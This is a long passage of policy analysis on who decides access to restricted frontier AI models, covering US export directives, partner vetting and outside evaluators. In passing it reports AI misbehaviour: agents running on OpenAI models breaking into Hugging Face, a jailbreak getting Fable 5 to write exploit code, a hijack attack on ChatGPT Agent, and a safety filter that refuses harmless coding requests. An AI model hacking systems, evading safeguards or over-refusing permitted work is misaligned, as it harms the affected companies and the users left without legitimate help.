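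### Who checks a partner after approval?

The partner checks its own compliance with most of the conditions that software cannot enforce. Its managers know whether they ran the background checks and whether someone has moved to another team. The developer sees the accounts and usually the prompts, but learns about the rest mainly by asking the partner. It also has some reason not to press a large customer too hard.

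Who reviews the prompts can depend on where the customer bought access. Google says it uses its own abuse-monitoring systems to enforce Anthropic's terms on its cloud platform. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting in which Amazon's staff review retained content and the model's developer sees none of it. That protects the customer's privacy, but the company that approved the customer has to rely on another company to notice misuse.

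Without inspecting anybody's offices, a developer could also ask administrators every few months to confirm that each user still belongs to the approved team, and then check a random sample. A duty to report unauthorised access, like the one in OpenAI's biology programme, would have helped in April only if the contractor had noticed the intruders.

The developer's own contractors are the hardest group for an outsider to assess. Customer programmes do not cover them. The EU code's background checks apply to access to unreleased weights, so a contractor who can only send prompts to an unreleased model may fall outside the rule. Anthropic has published detailed instructions for a bank that wants 25 people to use Mythos, but it has not published a comparable account of how it supervises the suppliers who work on its models before release.

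## How far does the US government decide who gets access?

Developers have mostly chosen which organisations get access, and those organisations have chosen the individual users. In June 2026 the US government became involved in both choices. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to choose their early users together with federal officials. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreigners everywhere, including its own foreign employees. The executive order is voluntary, but developers deciding whether to cooperate now know that the government can restrict access to their models without their consent.

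### What does the executive order provide for?

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, requires several agencies to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are good enough to count as covered frontier models. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model it is still building, but it may not learn how officials reached the answer, because they share their assessments only "as appropriate". The threshold depends only on cyber skill, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

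There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret. If they were published, developers would learn how to stay just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which skills worry the NSA. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark is a firmer basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

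A developer that takes part can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that this period comes before the release to partners, though news reports such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* often describe it as a preview before public release. For example, Project Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. With a full 30 days before the April date, officials would have had the model about three months before the public had anything comparable. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

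The order's most important clause for access decisions lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. As Mondaq notes, the order gives no criteria for choosing these partners. It also doesn't specify which agency represents the government, who decides if a developer wants a partner that officials oppose, or whether a rejected organisation would learn that officials had objected. Applicants to Anthropic's own programme can at least read the minimum conditions and check whether they meet them.

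The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. This limits the government less than it seems to. An analysis of the order in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have stopped an attempt. The disclaimer also applies only to that section. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon relied on one of those laws.

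### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

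On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

Americans could in principle have kept using both models, but the directive took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer. The identity checks in its restricted programmes would not have helped much, because they covered only a small group of vetted users and Fable was on general sale. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, some of whom might have been best placed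 to repair the safeguards.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as a request to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which turned up a few minor, previously known ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company later tested other models on the same material, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit.

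Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result is right, attackers could get everything the directive denied them elsewhere. The best argument for the directive is that a safeguard that fails on a harmless request might later fail on a dangerous one. That would justify asking for a fix, but it is a weaker reason to withdraw a product from everyone at a few hours' notice.

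### How the controls came off

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list had more than 100 entries, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

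This is the clearest case so far of the government deciding, organisation by organisation, who may use a model. The public does not know how officials drew up the list or whether Anthropic proposed the names.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
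| 1 July | The public | The approved US organisations, with other partners waiting |

Mythos, the more dangerous version, came back before Fable. This order makes sense because officials could limit Mythos to organisations they trusted, while Fable's safety depended on safeguards they doubted. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

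Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its current and future models, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick said in a post that day that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. "Approve" is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims preclearance.

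The government also stayed involved in choosing partners after the licence requirement ended. When the controls were lifted, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's domestic and international partners. From 1 July, a student in Lisbon could buy Fable 5, but a Portuguese electricity company in Glasswing might still have been waiting for Mythos 5, even though no export licence was required.

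### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI received no export letter, but it limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the Mythos list, the company previewed the model to what it called a small group of trusted partners instead of releasing it to everyone as planned.

Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing those partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that officials approved each name or that they just received a list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". He would have had little reason to complain if OpenAI had only sent a list, so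 officials probably had some say, or he expected them to.

OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank argues that the June directive was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only.

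The timing fits that argument but does not prove it, because OpenAI also sells to the government and had its own reasons to stay on good terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, provided better evidence in July, when a member of Congress asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal", and that developers who did not follow the order's process now knew it could restrict their models, according to S&P Global (2026).

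### How does partner approval work now?

In July CNBC reported that developers would need approval for their partner lists through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The White House denied this. The executive order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but gives it no role in choosing partners. If CNBC was right, officials would have had something close to a veto over partners, rather than the collaboration described in the order.

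The framework that should have settled the question is secret. The order gave agencies 60 days to design it, and the administration finished around the deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it among the unanswered questions. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

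*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Developers reportedly host a model under review in a secure environment, and their own employees face limits on using it for the 30 days. If the report is right about those limits, the government has a say over staff access as well as partner access. Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, so such limits would change how a developer works. This is a second-hand account of a classified document, and nobody outside can check it.

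The government helps review applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access, including for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Less is known about the government's role at OpenAI. It is not public whether officials approved any customers for GPT-6 Cyber, which also came out in November. It is also not public whether the NSA designated either model as a covered frontier model, or whether either company gave the government its 30 days.

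Developers probably choose most of their customers alone, consult officials about the most dangerous permissions, and show the government the names of a new model's first users. This is an inference from Anthropic's rules and from what happened in June and July. The unpublished framework could give officials either more power or less.

### Is there a legal basis for the June directive?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the act lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get an item. Commerce does this in an "is informed" letter, which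 takes effect immediately and without public consultation. It had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The provision on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the directive covered every foreign person in the world, so even a Canadian paralegal using Fable to summarise contracts needed a licence. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking skills gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

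It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought the power did not yet exist, though legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

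Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. The rules exclude object code, the form that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that laborious route does not count as a release, the essay argues, distillation probably should not either.

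Another theory is that export rules cover a model's answers. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably includes an answer that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help make.

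The legal case is much stronger for model weights, because they are the technology. If a French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco can open the weights file, Commerce can plausibly call that a release to France. If she types a question into Fable like any customer, only the answer seems to have gone to France. Commerce's legal basis was therefore strongest for restricting a small number of foreign engineers and weakest for the part of the directive that affected hundreds of millions of people.

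Rozenshtein still thought the framework "facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's attempt earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The legal analyses that came afterwards were more sceptical.

### The case for giving officials a say

The government has information that developers lack. Intelligence agencies may know that a hostile state has placed somebody inside a software company, or is attacking a certain make of pump controller this month. Neither fact would appear in an application to Anthropic. Memorandum 11's offer to help companies vet their staff is based on the same reasoning. The government also has to deal with the consequences if attackers use a model to shut down a power grid, while the developer's losses are limited to bankruptcy.

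Developers also have a conflict of interest. Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The accusation is partisan, but Anthropic did have a conflict, since it was about to list its shares and earned nothing from a model it had switched off. Officials could also speak up for users that bring developers little money. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access, and a developer has little commercial reason to put them first.

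Few of the critics reject government power altogether. They object mainly to how the administration used its power in June. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found it unacceptably risky. The Center for American Progress also wants the president to have a temporary power to restrict models.

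### Secret standards and political favour

Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic could not tell from the letter what repair would be enough. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, whether other models had the same capability, what would get the controls lifted, and who in the administration would decide. A published standard would answer those questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether the department followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process.

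The Center for American Progress warns that officials using an unpublished standard could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. They could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Nobody has shown that anything like these hypothetical cases has happened, but under the current secrecy, the public might never find out if it did.

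There are several reasons to suspect that politics influenced the June export directive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the directive. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

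Some evidence suggests that the administration was not pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI, with which it had a much better relationship, to hold back GPT-5.6. It also lifted the controls on Anthropic within 18 days. Still, OpenAI got a request before launch, while Anthropic got an order after launch. An outsider would need to know what officials knew about each model to judge whether that difference was fair.

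### What does the administration say in reply?

Kessler gave the fullest public defence of the directive at a House hearing that S&P Global reported on 17 July. A Democratic member asked whether a complaint from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would not confirm or deny that the call took place. When she asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

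Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. Still, the government's published case would be much better if it included CAISI's assessment.

Kessler also said that the directive went through no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not require their sign-off. A single department could therefore cut off worldwide access to two models with less review than one export licence requires. These letters are meant to be fast, and a slow review would be dangerous in a real emergency. This directive, however, responded to a jailbreak that the two sides then discussed for more than two weeks.

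Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier models and pointed to the executive order as the framework for now. But when Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

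### What happens to allies?

Lutnick cited fears about China, Russia and other countries of concern, but the directive treated a British hospital the same way as a Chinese intelligence unit. The exception of 26 June did not help most allies, because the approved organisations were American. Their foreign employees could use Mythos 5, so a German engineer could use it at an approved American bank but not at a German one.

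Before the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too much on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. European institutions had spent the spring trying to persuade Anthropic to give one EU agency access, and now they had to worry that the US government might also restrict it.

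Cutting allies off also hurts the United States. American and European companies run much of the same software, so a flaw that a Dutch team reports gets patched in the United States too. In an open letter on 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts called for the directive to be lifted. The number had passed 100 by the time of the AP report that Broadband Breakfast carried as *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The signatories argued that the directive could help adversaries more than it hurt them, because attackers would keep using other tools while defenders lost their best one.

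The government's concern about allies has some basis. Each additional country brings more users and more places where an account or a document can leak, and American officials have less power to investigate abroad. But these risks are a reason to set conditions on foreign partners, such as those Anthropic already sets for its higher tiers. Conner notes that it is still unclear whether the secret framework stops developers from sharing covered models with foreign governments. An allied agency that wants to plan its defences around one of these models cannot find out whether it will be allowed to use the next one.

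### Who can review a government refusal?

Suppose the water utility is refused Specialized Access after Anthropic reviews its application with the government. The utility may not learn whether Anthropic or an official objected. If it complains to the government, officials can truthfully reply that Anthropic runs the programme. The executive order gives the utility no enforceable right, and it could not show that anyone had misapplied the criteria, because they are not published.

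An export directive is easier to challenge in court than a private request to a developer, like the one OpenAI received, because the directive is a signed document. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, eleven days after Lutnick's letter. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may have had little left to decide. A customer who is denied access because of a private request has much less to sue over, even if the effect on that customer is the same.

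Courts also have limited room to review export decisions. Section 4821 of the 2018 act, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2021), exempts decisions made under the act from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies for acting arbitrarily. A challenger must instead make a harder argument, such as that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. In 2025 the administration declared trade matters in general exempt from that law's requirements because they involve foreign affairs. A trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to decide for themselves how far that exemption reaches.

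One example is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign companies. Moloney (2025) wants to protect the department's power to make these listings, but concedes that they often lack transparency, involve long delays and get only limited review in court.

Congress can ask questions that a court cannot, and members of both parties have done so. Several senators have also written to the administration about the framework. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Pending bills address parts of this. But Congress oversees policy, so a committee is unlikely to take up the case of one utility or small security firm.

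Foreign applicants are in the weakest position to challenge a refusal. They have no representative in Congress and may struggle to bring a case in an American court. An allied government that is refused access can complain through diplomatic channels, but its complaint goes to the same government that refused it.

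## Does anyone independent check these decisions?

Company boards, regulators, courts and outside evaluators all supervise frontier developers in some way, and any of them might review an access decision. Such a body is a real check only if it is independent of the decision-maker, has a remit that covers the decision, sees the records, and can change the outcome.

| Body | Independent of the developer? | Does its remit cover access decisions? | Can it see the records? | Can it change the outcome? |
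|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mostly; trustees have no financial stake | Only through the board | Through directors | Indirectly, by choosing directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Partly | It covers safety and security, so it could | Probably | Yes, it can delay a release |
| US testing institute (CAISI) | Mostly, but it belongs to the Commerce Department | No, it tests models | Only what developers share | Not by itself |
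| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly | No, it tests models | Only what developers share | No |
| California, under SB 53 | Yes | Published policies and serious incidents | Some; more in a lawsuit | It can seek fines in court |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Yes | Similar to California | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Some staff vetting, but probably not partner choice | It can demand them | It can order changes and impose fines |
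| Courts | Yes | Only where somebody has a legal claim | They can order disclosure | Yes, usually long afterwards |
| Whistleblowers | No, they work there | Whatever they happen to know | Whatever their job lets them see | Only by alerting others |
| Outside evaluators | Partly | No, they mostly test models and safeguards | Only what developers grant | No |

### Company boards

Unlike outsiders, directors could overrule a chief executive's choice of partners on the day it is made. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. Its trustees hold no shares, so they gain nothing if the company admits a large customer. But they do not run the company, so a trustee who disliked the Glasswing list would have to persuade the directors or wait for a chance to replace one. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the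 arrangement without the trustees' consent.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can delay a model's release. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had led to delays on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but complained that the public knows little about when and why the committee acted.

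A committee that can stop a release could presumably also ask who has access to the model and why. But there is no public evidence that it examines individual applicants or hires, and a part-time committee could review only a sample of them.

Its independence is also in dispute. *OpenAI Report Card*, another campaign site, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The nine have duties to both a charitable mission and a company preparing to sell shares. That is a conflict of interest in principle, but Kolter also said that nobody had resisted the committee's requests for delay.

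### Government testing institutes

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models under voluntary agreements. Their work can be very good. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. The UK institute worked on safeguards against biological misuse.

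In May 2026 the US government also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Neither institute has a published role in deciding whether a developer was right to admit one security firm and refuse another.

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that CAISI is too close to industry, partly because it calls itself companies' "primary point of contact" in the government. For access decisions, its closeness to the rest of the government is probably the bigger problem. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which cut off Anthropic's models in June and cited the centre's evaluation when Congress asked why. If a company that was refused access asked CAISI to review that directive, it would be asking the department to review its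 own decision. The British institute doesn't have this conflict, but it has no authority over which customers an American company serves.

### What can regulators demand?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how they use third parties to assess those risks, but the law does not require an outside auditor. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer published a rule on who could access its model weights and then broke it, the attorney general would have a case, though a developer that published only a vague rule would face less legal risk.

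The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The April breach of Mythos Preview probably would not qualify, since there is no evidence that the group took weights or hurt anybody.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet apply to any developer.

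The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of any regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the EU's code of practice includes background checks on people with access to unreleased weights, the office could plausibly ask Anthropic or OpenAI to prove it had done them.

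Its authority over the choice of partners is much more doubtful. The AI Act regulates how a developer manages a model's risks, but doesn't give a Portuguese electricity company the right to use Mythos. A model that a developer offers only to American partners may not be on the EU market.

### Courts and whistleblowers

Courts are independent of both the developers and the administration and can make either hand over records, but someone first needs a legal claim. A rejected employee may have one under discrimination law, but a rejected customer usually doesn't, because companies can mostly choose whom they sell to.

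A state can also sue. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he called an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta cited 80 incidents, including one in July in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The lawsuit could bring out internal documents that no evaluator has seen. But it concerns what OpenAI's models did, so records of who had access to them would come out only if they were relevant to that.

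Most of the people who could report a bad access decision work at the company that made it. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect reports to private evaluators or journalists. It also might not cover a human resources employee who noticed that background checks had lapsed, though other California law protects employees who report legal violations to the government.

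OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, according to the newsletter thezvi. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. It is not publicly known whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, colleagues who deal with evaluators have now seen that a dispute about sharing information can get them fired.

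### Does anybody review partner lists or staff vetting?

Under the laws, programme rules and evaluation agreements described here, no outside body is responsible for regularly reviewing which partners a developer admits or refuses, or how well it vets its staff. The closest equivalents are security certification, in which an auditor may sample personnel records, and the EU AI Office's power to ask about people with access to model weights.

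This conclusion comes from reading public documents, without a dedicated search for such reviewers. A little-known arrangement could exist, and a confidential one would not appear in public documents. A developer could easily settle the question by saying who outside the company, if anyone, has seen its list of refused applicants.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the largest developers agreed to let in more outsiders. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

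The signatories accepted four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, and an internal team checks the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set up a common or government-appointed auditor, or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor will see.

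The accord mentions unauthorised access only by models, not by people. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could do everything the accord asks for without finding out who the model's users were. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

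### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator

Anthropic had made a more ambitious promise two weeks earlier. In an essay on 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman then promised OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access for embedded evaluators "comparable to an employee's". They would observe models during training, talk to employees, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

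Read broadly, that would include decisions about who gets Mythos, because choosing users is part of deploying a restricted model. The tasks Anthropic listed are narrower: attacking models to find their flaws, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and testing safeguards. Anthropic said many details were still unsettled, and there is no public account of who will screen Faculty's staff.

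Faculty's independence is also open to question. Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). One condition, which Accenture does not appear to meet, was that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers.

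Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem, saying that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that the work was too urgent to wait. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive, and Anthropic said it would add other evaluators. It was in talks with METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, and METR would pay its own costs.

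METR also has ties to AI companies. David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It also reports METR's disclosure that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with others. There are only a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide, so a skilled evaluator with no ties would be hard to find. Accenture's commercial tie still seems more serious than METR's ties, because a critical report could put a large contract at risk.

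### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies how AI models behave. Goodfire, a company, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Length | What it can publish |
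|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, six people | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not public | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | A report, after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
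| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not public | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes, talks with employees and publication. Depending on the evaluation, assessors can get model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring records. None of the four agreements covers who may use OpenAI's restricted models or whether OpenAI's staff have the right level of access.

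**Transluce** has published the clearest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site from early December, with access to at least one internal-only model and to models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

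**Apollo Research** negotiated similar rights to explain the limits it works under. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to describe these conditions publicly an essential part of the deal.

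The rule on interviews matters for access decisions. If an engineer knew that half of the company could open a sensitive model, these terms would not let the engineer tell Apollo privately. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI first, and then either find the evidence itself or ask the company to confirm an embarrassing fact. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal.

**METR** can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems, if they can settle its scope.

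**Goodfire** is the hardest of the four to call a check. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it looks more like consultancy than independent review.

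### How much control should the developer keep?

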